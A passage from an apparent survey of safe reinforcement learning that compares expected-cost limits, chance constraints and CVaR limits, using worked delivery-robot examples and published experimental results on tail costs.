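Here κ is the size of the trust region, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one action and then returning to the old one.

This guarantee can be too loose to rule anything out. With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it permits an overshoot of about 140, but if each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of a whole run cannot exceed 100. The proof also assumes that the algorithm solves each update exactly, whereas the practical version uses approximations and estimates from samples. According to *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024), CPO guarantees that the constraint holds only in the limit of infinitely many samples, and in practice its costs tend to oscillate around the budget with high overshoot. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*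 (2026) describes CPO as bounding the "worst-case constraint violation" at each update. This phrase refers to the largest possible excess in the mean cost, and the bound does not limit the cost of the worst episode.

The 2017 experiments mostly allowed for such errors by adding a safety margin to the cost. The cost was 1 for being in an unsafe state, plus the estimated probability of entering one within a fixed time. The researchers added this margin to make the constraint easier to satisfy, but it meant that the agent incurred a cost for exposure to danger even when nothing went wrong.

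### What the experiments found

The early comparisons contradicted each other. In the 2017 experiments, CPO kept closer to the budget than a Lagrangian method, which often corrected too much or too little. Two years later, Ray and colleagues found the opposite on 18 harder navigation tasks with a budget of 25. They compared each algorithm with ordinary PPO, which ignores cost. CPO's excess over the budget was 59% of PPO's, and its reward was 78% of PPO's. PPO-Lagrangian's excess was under 3% of PPO's, but its reward was only 24% of PPO's, so it was safer partly because it did much less of the task. The comparison used three training runs per task and hand-tuned settings, which the researchers warned might not show either algorithm at its best.

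More recent results are better, at least during training. Belouadah and colleagues trained twelve algorithms on nine tasks, again with a budget of 25 and with five runs each. PPO-Lagrangian finished within budget on five tasks and exceeded the budget by less than 2 on three others. Their own algorithm finished within budget on all nine, but on one running task, another algorithm that also met the budget earned over 40% more reward.

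On the PointGoal navigation task, they report a cost of 22 for PPO-Lagrangian. Tetteh and Fleming measured 55 on a version of the same task, more than twice the budget, and the most costly episodes were worse still. The lower figure comes from the last hundred rounds of training and averages only the middle half of the results, which excludes the worst runs. The higher figure comes from running each finished policy for a hundred new episodes, in which it no longer chose actions at random. These differences may not explain the whole gap, but they are a reason not to treat a mean cost recorded in training as the mean cost of the deployed policy.

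## Limits on the probability of a bad outcome: chance constraints

The three delivery routes have the same mean cost, so a limit on expected cost either allows all three or rules out all three. A chance constraint can allow some and rule out others, because it requires the probability of a bad outcome to be at most a tolerance δ. Designers define a bad outcome in different ways, and the definition affects how strict the limit is and how hard it is to compute.

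A joint chance constraint applies to a whole run. The designer marks some states as safe and requires the agent to stay in them for all N steps with probability at least 1 − δ:

P(s₁, s₂, …, s_N are all safe) ≥ 1 − δ

In *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System*, Peng, Mu and colleagues (2020) train a simulated car under a constraint of this form. The car earns reward for driving fast and close behind another car, but it has to keep a gap of more than two metres for 80 steps, or eight seconds.

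A per-step constraint gives each step t its own tolerance, P(s_t is unsafe) ≤ δ_t. A cumulative chance constraint applies to the episode cost:

P(*C* > *d*) ≤ δ

This is the same as requiring the value at risk (VaR), the lowest cost level that *C* exceeds with probability at most δ, to be no higher than *d*. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups the cumulative form with the limit on expected cost, since both restrict a total, and treats limits on single steps separately. With δ = 0, the cumulative form requires the total cost to stay within budget with probability 1. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this as a separate formulation.

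### Small risks over long runs

A per-step limit can look strict and still allow frequent failures. If an agent runs a 0.1% risk at each of 1,000 independent steps, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the risk for the whole run at 5%, the agent would need a per-step risk of about 0.005%, twenty times stricter. In a run with no end, any fixed risk per step makes an eventual failure practically certain. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) describes joint constraints over an infinite horizon as an open challenge for methods that avoid conservative approximations.

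The 63% figure depends on the steps being independent. If one robot in a thousand leaves the depot with a defective brake and is unsafe at every step, while the others are always safe, the risk is 0.1% both per step and for the whole run. A per-step risk of 0.1% is compatible with any whole-run risk from 0.1% to 100%.

Some methods apply the limit repeatedly during a run. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, require that from each state the robot reaches, it stays safe over a window of future steps with at least a set probability. If the probability drops below that level, the robot's next actions must raise it again. Each check takes account of the current danger, but it also allows some further risk of failure. A robot that accepts an independent 1% risk in each of 100 successive windows has a 63% chance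 of failing at least once. The 2026 paper on infinite horizons raises a similar difficulty for controllers that plan several steps ahead, carry out the first step and then plan again. Even if each plan satisfies its own constraint, the probability of a failure over the whole run is hard to assess.

### Dividing a tolerance among steps

Designers can guarantee a joint limit by setting per-step tolerances that add up to no more than the joint tolerance. This works because, by Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. With a joint tolerance of 0.05 and 1,000 steps, a tolerance of 0.00005 for each step is therefore enough.

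*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) allows the shares to be unequal, as long as they add up to no more than the joint tolerance. Ono and Williams developed this idea, called risk allocation, in 2008, and *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) compares the tolerance to a resource that a planner distributes where it is most useful. If a route has ten steps through a crowded gateway and 990 across an empty square, the planner might allow a risk of 0.004 at each gateway step, 0.04 in total, and spread the remaining 0.01 over the square. Equal shares could leave the planner no permitted way through the gateway, while most of the tolerance for the square went unused.

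Boole's inequality is conservative because, as *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) points out, it neglects correlations. Suppose a robot enters a danger zone in 1% of its runs and stays there for 20 steps. The per-step probabilities add up to 0.20, so the bound rules this policy out under a joint tolerance of 0.05, although its probability of failure is only 0.01.

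The sum of the per-step probabilities is also the expected number of unsafe steps in a run. A designer can therefore limit this sum in an ordinary CMDP by assigning a cost of 1 to each unsafe step and setting the budget to δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an equivalent cost for humanoid and flying robots. It proves that, without discounting, any policy that meets the cost limit also meets the joint chance constraint. It adds that the two problems are not equivalent, because a policy can meet the chance constraint and still exceed the cost limit.

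δ is much stricter as a limit on the total risk over all steps than as a limit on the average risk per step. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) starts with a limit on the average. With 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05, this limit permits 50 unsafe steps per run, so every run could be unsafe. The paper therefore calls its condition necessary but not sufficient for safety, and adds a margin that restores the guarantee up to a chosen horizon.

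### When a CMDP is enough

A CMDP can express a joint chance constraint exactly if the first failure ends the run for practical purposes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) gives the example of a two-legged robot that falls over. The paper treats unsafe states as absorbing (the agent can never leave them) and assigns a cost of 1 only on entry. *C* is then 1 if the robot falls and 0 otherwise, so E[*C*] is the probability of a fall, and the limit E[*C*] ≤ δ is the chance constraint. All the methods for CMDPs then apply.

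Wagener and colleagues' version of this limit discounts later falls, so it constrains a weighted average of the failure probabilities over different horizons. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fall at step 500 has a weight of less than 0.007, so a policy that always fell at that step would satisfy a tolerance of 0.01.

If the robot can get up and carry on, the state also has to record whether it has already fallen. The designer can then penalize only the first fall, and the reduction works again. Without that record, the designer has to penalize every unsafe step, which brings back the conservative sum. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) compares these two penalties on a simulated vehicle and finds that penalizing every step gives more conservative policies.

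### Why the agent needs to know its remaining budget

A record of past failures is not enough for a cumulative constraint, because the agent may incur many small costs before it exceeds the budget. Suppose a robot has two junctions to cross and a budget of 5. Crossing fast always costs 3 and crossing slowly costs nothing, so the robot may cross fast at most once. If it tosses a coin before setting out to choose the junction it will cross fast, *C* is always 3. If it instead tosses a coin at each junction to decide whether to cross fast, it crosses both fast in a quarter of its runs, and *C* is then 6.

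Under either policy, the robot crosses each junction fast half the time. The visit frequencies and expected costs are identical, but the probabilities of exceeding the budget are 0 and 0.25. The linear program for CMDPs uses only those frequencies, so it cannot distinguish between the two policies.

The example also shows how the feasible set, the set of permitted policies, can be nonconvex. In a convex set, any point halfway between two members is also a member. The robot may go fast at only the first junction or only the second. Averaging those two policies at each junction gives a policy that goes fast with probability one half at both, which violates a tolerance of 0.05. An algorithm that searches by making small changes to a policy can get stuck in one part of a nonconvex set while a better policy lies in another.

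Lu and Yi deal with this by adding the remaining budget, b, to the state. In simplified form, let q(s, b, t) be the probability that a run now in state s at step t, with b left to spend, will end over budget. If the policy chooses action a, and this step costs c, then

q(s, b, t) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′, b − c, t + 1)

where the sum is over the possible next states s′. At the end of the run q is 1 if b is negative and 0 otherwise, so a computer can fill in a table of q backwards from the last step. To keep the table finite, they round the budget down and the costs up, which makes any rounding error fall on the safe side. The extra state makes the problem larger, and their guarantee for policies that do not randomize assumes a solver that can search the permitted policies. They do not claim that such a search is always fast.

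A robot with three crossings shows how the remaining budget changes behaviour. A fast crossing earns more reward but injures someone with probability 0.2, at a cost of 1, and a slow one is always safe. The budget is 1 and the tolerance 0.05. If the robot crosses fast every time, it exceeds the budget with probability 0.104. If it has to choose its speeds in advance, it can therefore go fast at only two crossings. The best policy that uses the remaining budget, without randomizing, goes fast at the first two and then decides as follows:

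| Injuries so far | Probability | Remaining budget | Third crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 1 | fast |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0 | slow |
| 2 | 0.04 | −1 | fast |

It makes 2.68 fast crossings on average and exceeds the budget with probability 0.04. The decision in the last row follows from the constraint, although it looks perverse.

### Penalties and multipliers

A learning agent usually estimates the probability of a violation by running its policy many times and counting the runs with a violation. Peng and colleagues simulate 8,192 runs for each update of the car's policy. The count alone does not show how to improve the policy, because a tiny change to it usually leaves the count the same. Peng and colleagues take the direction of improvement from the expected number of unsafe steps, but only while the measured safety is below the requirement. Once the policy meets the requirement, the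 algorithm goes back to maximizing reward.

The weight on safety also has to be set correctly. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) bases it on both the present and the accumulated shortfall in safety, much like the control-based methods for CMDPs. A penalty method uses only the present shortfall. If the penalty is small, the policy settles below the required level of safety, and if it is large, training oscillates. The accumulated part, which is the ordinary Lagrangian multiplier, keeps the policy from settling below that level.

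Very strict requirements create a further problem for the accumulated part. Suppose the requirement is 99.9% and an early policy is safe in 50% of its runs. One round then adds 0.499 to the accumulated shortfall. A perfectly safe policy exceeds the requirement by 0.001, so it takes 499 perfect rounds to offset that one, and the agent is far too cautious in the meantime. The 2021 method stops accumulating while the shortfall is large and accumulates more slowly while it is moderate.

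In a car-following simulation with requirements of 90% and 99.9%, this method met both. Penalty methods failed with both a small and a large weight, and the plain Lagrangian method broadly succeeded but oscillated at 90%. The researchers also tested a policy on a real wheeled robot, which had to keep its distance from a moving obstacle for 25 steps with probability 0.99. The robot avoided the obstacle in all five scenarios, even when the researchers steered the obstacle into the robot's path. Five successes are weak evidence that the policy meets a 99% requirement, since a robot that was safe only 90% of the time would pass five independent tests with probability 0.59.

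### How much safety the approximations add

In the 2020 car-following experiments, Peng and colleagues compared their direct method with a Lagrangian method that used Boole's inequality and with fixed penalties:

| Method | Safety and reward, 90% required | Safety and reward, 99.9% required |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate of the probability | 90.28%, 50.17 | 99.88%, 44.04 |
| Boole's inequality with a multiplier | 99.72%, 31.84 | 99.43%, 29.89 |
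| Fixed penalty of 10 | 0.18%, 196.10 | 0.18%, 196.10 |
| Fixed penalty of 20 | 100%, 43.07 | 100%, 43.07 |

When the requirement was 90%, the method based on Boole's inequality was safe in more than 99% of runs and gave up over a third of the reward. The researchers attribute this to the inequality, but that can hardly be the whole explanation, because the same method fell short of a 99.9% requirement and was slightly less safe than under the 90% one. Its safety barely changed with the tolerance, so the training process probably contributed too. The method also had to learn without the model of the cars' motion that the direct method used.

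Cantelli's inequality gives a different safe approximation, for cumulative constraints. If *C* has mean μ below *d* and variance σ², then

P(*C* ≥ *d*) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (*d* − μ)²)

An algorithm that keeps the right-hand side at or below δ satisfies the chance constraint for any distribution, as long as the mean and variance it uses are correct. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* uses the bound because every run with a cost helps to estimate the mean and variance, while only the rare violations help to estimate the probability of a violation by counting.

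With a tolerance of 0.02, the algorithm's violation probabilities on three simulated tasks averaged 0.002, 0.011 and 0.016. On the first task, in which a four-legged robot has to run fast on a limited battery, it earned a reward of 81. CPO, which counted violations directly, earned 203, but its violation probability was 0.030, above the tolerance. The comparison used 30 training runs per method. On two of the tasks, no run satisfied the Cantelli condition by the end, yet most were still within the tolerance, so the condition was much stricter than the tolerance required.

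Assuming a normal distribution would be less conservative, but it can be badly wrong. Given the mean and variance on the battery task, a normal distribution implies a violation probability of around one in a billion. The actual probability was about two million times higher.

A conservative limit does not always reduce the return much. Markov's inequality states that, if costs are never negative, P(*C* ≥ *d*) is at most E[*C*]/*d*, so the limit E[*C*] ≤ δ*d* guarantees that P(*C* ≥ *d*) ≤ δ. Lu and Yi compared this limit with the chance constraint in a simulated power grid, where a battery had to avoid overloading transmission lines with a tolerance of 0.15. The best return was 4.455 under the expected-cost limit and 4.464 under the chance constraint, a difference of about 0.2%.

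### The three routes

For the delivery robot, take the constraint P(*C* > 5) ≤ 0.05, with one delivery per episode.

| Route | P(*C* > 5) | Verdict | Bound from Markov | Bound from Cantelli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | fails | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.01 | passes | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| C | 0 | passes | 0.20 | 0 |

Route A fails because it injures someone too often, even though its injuries are a tenth as severe as those on Route B. A designer who relied on Markov's inequality would reject all three routes, and one who relied on Cantelli's would accept only Route C. Cantelli's bound is high for Route B because its rare cost of 100 makes the variance large.

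Whether a route passes also depends on the threshold *d* and on what counts as an episode. With *d* = 0.5, Route C would fail, because its slight injury would exceed the threshold on every delivery. With *d* = 10, Route A would pass, because its injuries have a cost of exactly 10. If an episode covered six deliveries and the limit stayed the same, no route would pass. Route B would then exceed the threshold with probability 0.059, and Route C would always exceed it, because its six slight injuries would add up to 6.

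### Costs beyond the threshold

The severity of an injury makes no difference once its cost exceeds the threshold. If an injury on Route B cost 10,000 instead of 100, the route's mean cost would rise from 1 to 100, but the route would still satisfy the constraint. A designer can add a second constraint with a higher threshold, such as P(*C* > 50) ≤ 0.001, which would rule out Route B. Injuries with costs above the highest threshold would still all count the same.

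Further cost also makes no difference once an episode has exceeded its budget. This is why the robot with three crossings goes fast after two injuries, although it is careful after one. A slow crossing would prevent an expected 0.2 injuries, but the run already counts as a violation, so the robot would give up reward without making a violation less likely. This policy is optimal for the problem as stated, not a mistake in learning.

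An agent may even have a reason to violate the constraint on purpose. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* notes that an optimal policy may occasionally do so, and *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) shows this in simulations. Its controllers minimize a running cost that measures performance, not harm. In the simplest environment, the standard controller's average running cost was 16.38 on safe runs and 0.96 on unsafe ones, because it used its tolerance for violations to take unsafe courses with a low running cost. The averages imply that about two runs in five were unsafe, so the tolerance was far looser than most safety requirements, and a controller with a stricter one would gain less from deliberate violations.

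The paper's remedy is to optimize performance only over the runs that stay safe. This removes the reward for breaking the constraint, but after a violation the agent has no reason to limit further damage, because nothing it does in that run counts any more. With this change, the average cost of unsafe runs rose to 6.85, while that of safe runs hardly changed.

Penalizing every unsafe step limits the probability of failure less exactly, but an agent that has entered a dangerous area can still lower its total penalty by leaving. A separate limit on expected injuries can have a similar effect if it is tight enough to make its multiplier positive. Otherwise the robot still takes the third crossing fast.

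## Limits on the severity of the worst cases: conditional value at risk

Under a chance constraint, Route B passes whether its rare injury costs 100 or 10,000. A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) is sensitive to that difference, because CVaR is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR_α(*C*) ≤ *d*

With α = 0.05, a designer could run the policy for 1,000 episodes, average the 50 highest costs and compare the result with *d*. At α = 1 the average covers every episode, so CVaR equals the mean cost. As α approaches 0, CVaR approaches the highest possible cost.

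Value at risk (VaR) at tolerance α is roughly the cost at which the worst fraction α of outcomes begins, and CVaR is the average cost of those outcomes. The table gives both for the three delivery routes at α = 0.05.

| Route | VaR | CVaR | CVaR at most 15 | P(*C* > 5) at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | passes | fails |
| B | 0 | 20 | fails | passes |
| C | 1 | 1 | passes | passes |

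Route A injures someone on one delivery in ten, so the worst 5% of its deliveries all cost 10, and its CVaR is 10. The worst 5% on Route B consist of the 1% that injure someone and another 4% that cost nothing, so its CVaR is (0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 0) / 0.05 = 20. The CVaR limit therefore allows Route A and rules out Route B, which is the reverse of the chance constraint's result. If an injury on Route B cost 10,000, the route's CVaR would rise to 2,000.

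The choice of α matters as much as the choice of budget. At α = 0.01, Route B has a CVaR of 100 and Route A still has 10. At α = 0.10 or above, the worst fraction α of outcomes includes every injury on either route, so CVaR is the mean divided by α, and the two routes are equal again.

### Calculating CVaR

Some papers define CVaR as the average of the costs above VaR. On Route B that average is 100, and the average of the costs at or above VaR is 1. Neither equals 20, the average over the worst 5% of deliveries, because 99% of deliveries cost exactly 0 and the worst 5% includes only some of them. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) warn in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (another name for CVaR) that most definitions agree for continuous losses but may differ when the distribution has jumps, as it does here.

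A formula in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, by Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), gives CVaR without first finding VaR:

CVaR_α(*C*) = min over t of { t + E[max(*C* − t, 0)] / α }

Here t is a trial threshold, and max(*C* − t, 0) is the amount by which the episode cost exceeds it. Raising t by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts P(*C* > t)/α times that amount from the second. This lowers the total as long as P(*C* > t) is greater than α, so the minimum is at VaR. For the three routes, with α = 0.05, the expression has these values:

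| t | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | **20** | 20 |
| 1 | 19 | 20.8 | **1** |
| 10 | **10** | 28 | 10 |

The lowest value for each route, in bold, is its CVaR. The 1999 paper assumes continuous loss distributions for simplicity. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), by the same two researchers, extends the theory to distributions with jumps.

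They developed the method for choosing financial portfolios, but it suits sequential decisions too, and researchers now also use CVaR to fine-tune language models. A policy satisfies the limit if there is any t for which

E[max(*C* − t, 0)] ≤ α(*d* − t)

For a fixed t, this is an ordinary limit on an expected cost, except that the agent incurs the cost only at the end of the episode, for the excess over t. A designer can therefore try different values of t and apply CMDP methods to each.

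As with a cumulative chance constraint, the state has to include the cost so far. For the robot with two junctions, CVaR at α = 0.05 is 3 if it tosses a single coin before setting out and 6 if it tosses a coin at each junction, although the visit frequencies are the same in both cases.

### What the limit guarantees

VaR is never higher than CVaR, as Rockafellar and Uryasev note. If CVaR is at most *d*, then VaR is too, and so P(*C* > *d*) ≤ α. Every CVaR limit therefore implies a chance constraint with the same budget. For example, a CVaR of at most 15 at α = 0.05 ensures that no more than 5% of deliveries cost over 15. Route A's injuries cost 10, so it meets this CVaR limit even though it fails the chance constraint with a threshold of 5. A chance constraint does not imply the matching CVaR limit, since only 1% of deliveries by Route B cost over 15 but its CVaR is 20.

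CVaR is never lower than the mean, so a limit on CVaR also limits expected cost. If costs cannot be negative, CVaR is at most the mean divided by α. A designer who can control only the mean could therefore guarantee a CVaR of at most 25 at α = 0.1 by keeping the mean at or below 2.5, but this would rule out many policies that have a higher mean and still satisfy the CVaR limit.

CVaR has a further advantage over VaR when several risks add up. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, call a risk measure coherent if it has four properties. In terms of costs, they are:

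- a policy that costs at least as much as another in every event is at least as risky;
- a sure extra cost raises the risk by exactly that cost;
- doubling all costs doubles the risk;
- the risk of a combined total is no greater than the sum of the separate risks.

VaR lacks the last property, called subadditivity. Suppose two robots each have an independent 4% chance of causing an injury that costs 10. At α = 0.05, each robot has a VaR of 0. The chance that at least one of them injures someone is 7.8%, so their total cost has a VaR of 10. An operator who checked only each robot's VaR would miss this risk. Each robot's CVaR is 8, and the pair's is about 10.3, below the sum of 16. Because CVaR is subadditive, the sum of the limits on individual robots' CVaR is a valid limit for the fleet. CVaR, like any coherent measure, also equals the worst-case mean cost over a set of altered probabilities,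 which makes it useful to designers who doubt their model.

### Costs outside the tail

Route A would have the same CVaR at α = 0.05 if it injured someone on every delivery. CVaR at this level averages only the worst 5% of deliveries, and on Route A those all cause injuries already. The mean would rise from 1 to 10, so a designer could rule out the more dangerous version by also limiting expected cost.

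CVaR depends only on the average cost within the tail. With a 5% tail, a 1% chance of a cost of 100 and a 0.1% chance of a cost of 1,000 both give a CVaR of 20. Anyone who thinks one of these is worse must build that judgment into the cost function, as in a CMDP.

Spectral risk measures are more flexible. They take a weighted average of all the possible costs, and never give a worse outcome less weight than a better one of equal probability. CVaR is the special case that gives equal weight to the worst fraction α and none to the rest. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) points out that every other member of the family can be built from CVaRs. A simple example is half the mean plus half the CVaR. At α = 0.05, this is 5.5 for Route A, 10.5 for Route B and 1 for Route C. If Route A injured someone on every delivery, its value would rise to 10.

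### How agents learn the tail

The direct way to estimate CVaR is to run the policy many times and average the outcomes of the worst episodes. This uses little of the data, since an average over the worst tenth of a hundred episodes uses only ten of them. Hou and colleagues note that when an algorithm uses such samples to estimate how to improve the policy, the noise in its estimates can grow in proportion to 1/α.

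Many algorithms therefore train a critic, a neural network that predicts future cost from the current state and action. An ordinary critic predicts the mean cost, while a quantile critic predicts several quantiles, such as the 0.95 quantile, which is the cost that 95% of outcomes do not exceed. To learn this quantile, the algorithm raises its estimate by 0.95 of a small fixed amount whenever the observed cost is higher and lowers it by 0.05 of that amount otherwise. These changes balance when 5% of costs are higher than the estimate. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to track a single VaR. Quantile critics usually apply a smoothed version of the rule to many quantiles at once, and they replace the observed total cost with the cost of the current time step plus the predictions for the next state.

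The average of the highest predicted quantiles is then an estimate of CVaR, and the agent maximizes its expected return minus λ times that estimate. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* adjusts λ much as an ordinary Lagrangian method does, but uses the CVaR of recent episodes' costs instead of their mean, so λ depends on costs that have occurred even when the critic's predictions are wrong.

The number of quantiles limits how rare an event the critic can represent. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) places M quantiles at the levels (m − 0.5)/M, for m from 1 to M, so with 16 quantiles the highest level is about 0.97. Since 99% of deliveries by Route B have a cost of 0, a perfectly trained critic of this kind would predict 0 at every level, and the injury would not affect its predictions. The critic would need more than 50 quantiles to represent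 the injury. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* instead trains a network that can predict a quantile at any level, and draws levels at random from the tail. With α = 0.05, one draw in five would fall in the top 1%.

Prediction errors also matter more in a smaller tail. The same paper proves that if the quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, the error in CVaR is at most δ/√α. With δ = 2, this bound is about 9 at α = 0.05 and 20 at α = 0.01. In the paper's tests, the algorithm had the lowest cost on seven of ten tasks. But the main results are mean costs, as Tetteh and Fleming point out, so they do not show what happened in the worst episodes.

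In practice, a network can predict a 0.9 quantile that is lower than its 0.8 quantile, which is impossible for true quantiles. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a training method that keeps the quantiles in order. It also adds information about accumulated cost to the state so that the critic can use it.

Hou and colleagues avoid modelling the tail by training five critics to predict mean cost and penalizing actions on which the critics disagree. Across 175 training runs on five tasks, no competing method achieved both a higher return and a lower CVaR than theirs on any task. However, the critics' disagreement does not measure tail risk. If an action has a cost of 100 one time in a hundred and no cost otherwise, five accurate critics will all predict a mean of 1, and the penalty will be practically zero.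 The researchers acknowledge that the penalty provides no safety guarantee.

It also matters which costs make up the tail. Wang and colleagues limit the CVaR of the single-period cost in a process that runs indefinitely. They acknowledge that this measure cannot distinguish isolated bad periods from clusters of them. A robot that blocks a fire exit for one minute in every twenty would have the same CVaR as one that repeatedly leaves it clear for nineteen hours and then blocks it for an hour.

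### A plan that the agent later rejects

A CVaR calculated at the start of an episode can conflict with one calculated later. Suppose that α = 0.1 and that an episode has a 10% chance of incurring a cost of 20 whatever the robot does. Otherwise, the robot reaches a junction where it must choose between a certain cost of 2 and a 10% chance of a cost of 10.

| | Sure cost | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at the start | 20 | 20 |
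| CVaR at the junction | 2 | 10 |
| Mean cost at the junction | 2 | 1 |

At the start, the unavoidable cost of 20 makes up the entire worst tenth of outcomes, so the choice at the junction does not affect CVaR. If the gamble earns slightly more reward, the robot plans to take it. Once the robot reaches the junction, the cost of 20 is no longer possible, and the gamble has a CVaR of 10, while the alternative has a CVaR of 2. If the robot recalculates CVaR there with a limit of, for example, 5, it abandons its plan. This reversal is called time inconsistency. A limit applied only at the start does not protect the person whom the gamble might injure, because an unrelated accident already accounts for the whole tail.

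Gagne and Dayan give an example in which the two calculations contradict each other even without a difference in reward. Outcomes are gains, so the lowest are the worst. An agent receives 2 with probability 0.9. Otherwise it must choose between a sure 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 2 with probability 0.1. At the start, everything that can follow this choice falls in the worst tenth of outcomes, so CVaR equals the mean of the chosen option. The agent prefers the gamble, whose mean is 0.7, to the sure 0. When it reaches the choice, however, the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes is a loss of 2, so it prefers the sure 0.

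One remedy is for the agent to keep to the calculation made at the start, which it can do by fixing the threshold t in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula and tracking its cost so far. Another approach adjusts α along the way. In Gagne and Dayan's example, α rises from 0.1 to 1 when the agent reaches the second choice, so it judges the gamble by its mean.

Adjusting α correctly has proved difficult. Some popular algorithms add a list of possible risk levels to the state and plan backwards from the end of the episode. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that for CVaR these algorithms can miss the best policy however fine the list is, contrary to what earlier work held. A method of this kind does work for VaR. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the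 failures to constraints that can be inconsistent for the policy the algorithm returns, and recommends training a separate policy for each level of risk.

If a quantile critic averages the top quantiles at the same α in every state, the agent in effect recalculates CVaR at every step, which Gagne and Dayan show is time-inconsistent. Adjusting λ according to the CVaR of whole episodes changes the strength of the penalty, but the agent still recalculates CVaR at every step.

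### Nested risk measures

A nested risk measure avoids the conflict by applying CVaR at every step to the CVaR of the next step. At the junction, the robot values the gamble at 10 and the sure cost at 2, so it takes the sure cost. When it calculates the risk at the start, it uses the value of 2 for that later choice. The plan and the later choice always agree, and according to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), the best policy depends only on the current state. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops learning algorithms for nested spectral measures, which include nested CVaR.

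The drawback of the nested measure is that caution builds up from step to step. At the junction, the robot accepts a mean cost of 2 when it could have had 1. Over a longer run, a chain of unlucky steps can determine the whole evaluation even if it is extremely improbable. Gagne and Dayan add such a chain to their example. After the agent reaches the second choice, a loss of 5 occurs only if three further events all happen, each with a probability of 10%. The chance of this loss is one in a thousand at the second choice and one in ten thousand at the start. With α = 0.1, each unlucky event makes up the entire worst tenth of outcomes at its step, so the nested measure values the entire course of action at −5, and the agent takes a sure loss of 4 instead.

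They also compare the approaches on a simulated grid. An agent gains 3 by leaving at the goal on the right and loses 2 by leaving on the left. Each move may make it slip down a row, towards a drop where it loses 15, and a move to the right is twice as likely to cause a slip. With α = 0.18, an agent that keeps to its initial calculation heads for the goal from every square, including those beside the drop. One that recalculates CVaR at each step sets out for the goal but turns back if it slips. The nested agent gives up at the start. At much higher or lower values of α, the three behave more alike. The researchers calculated the first agent's policy by interpolating between 21 risk levels, so it may not be exactly optimal, given the later result by Hau and colleagues.

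### The tails of trained agents

Tests usually report only mean costs, so they don't measure the problem these methods address. Tetteh and Fleming therefore averaged the ten highest costs in each final policy's 100 test episodes. They call a policy tail-safe if this average is at most 25, the usual budget for the mean cost.

The first experiments tested five algorithms that limit expected cost but update the policy in different ways: CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS.

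| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
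| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The worst tenth had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. But only CPO kept its mean cost within budget, so the mean alone would have shown a failure in the other eight rows. The comparison is also uneven, since PointGoal1 is the only task that all five algorithms ran on.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger kinds of constraint on PointGoal1, where hazards are dense:

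- The first learns which states still allow the robot to avoid a violation, and in the remaining states it ignores reward and reduces the violation.
- The second adds the unspent share of the budget to the state and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget has run out.
- The third adjusts λ according to the worst of the last ten training episodes, or to their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
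- The fourth uses a critic with 32 quantiles and penalizes the highest ones.

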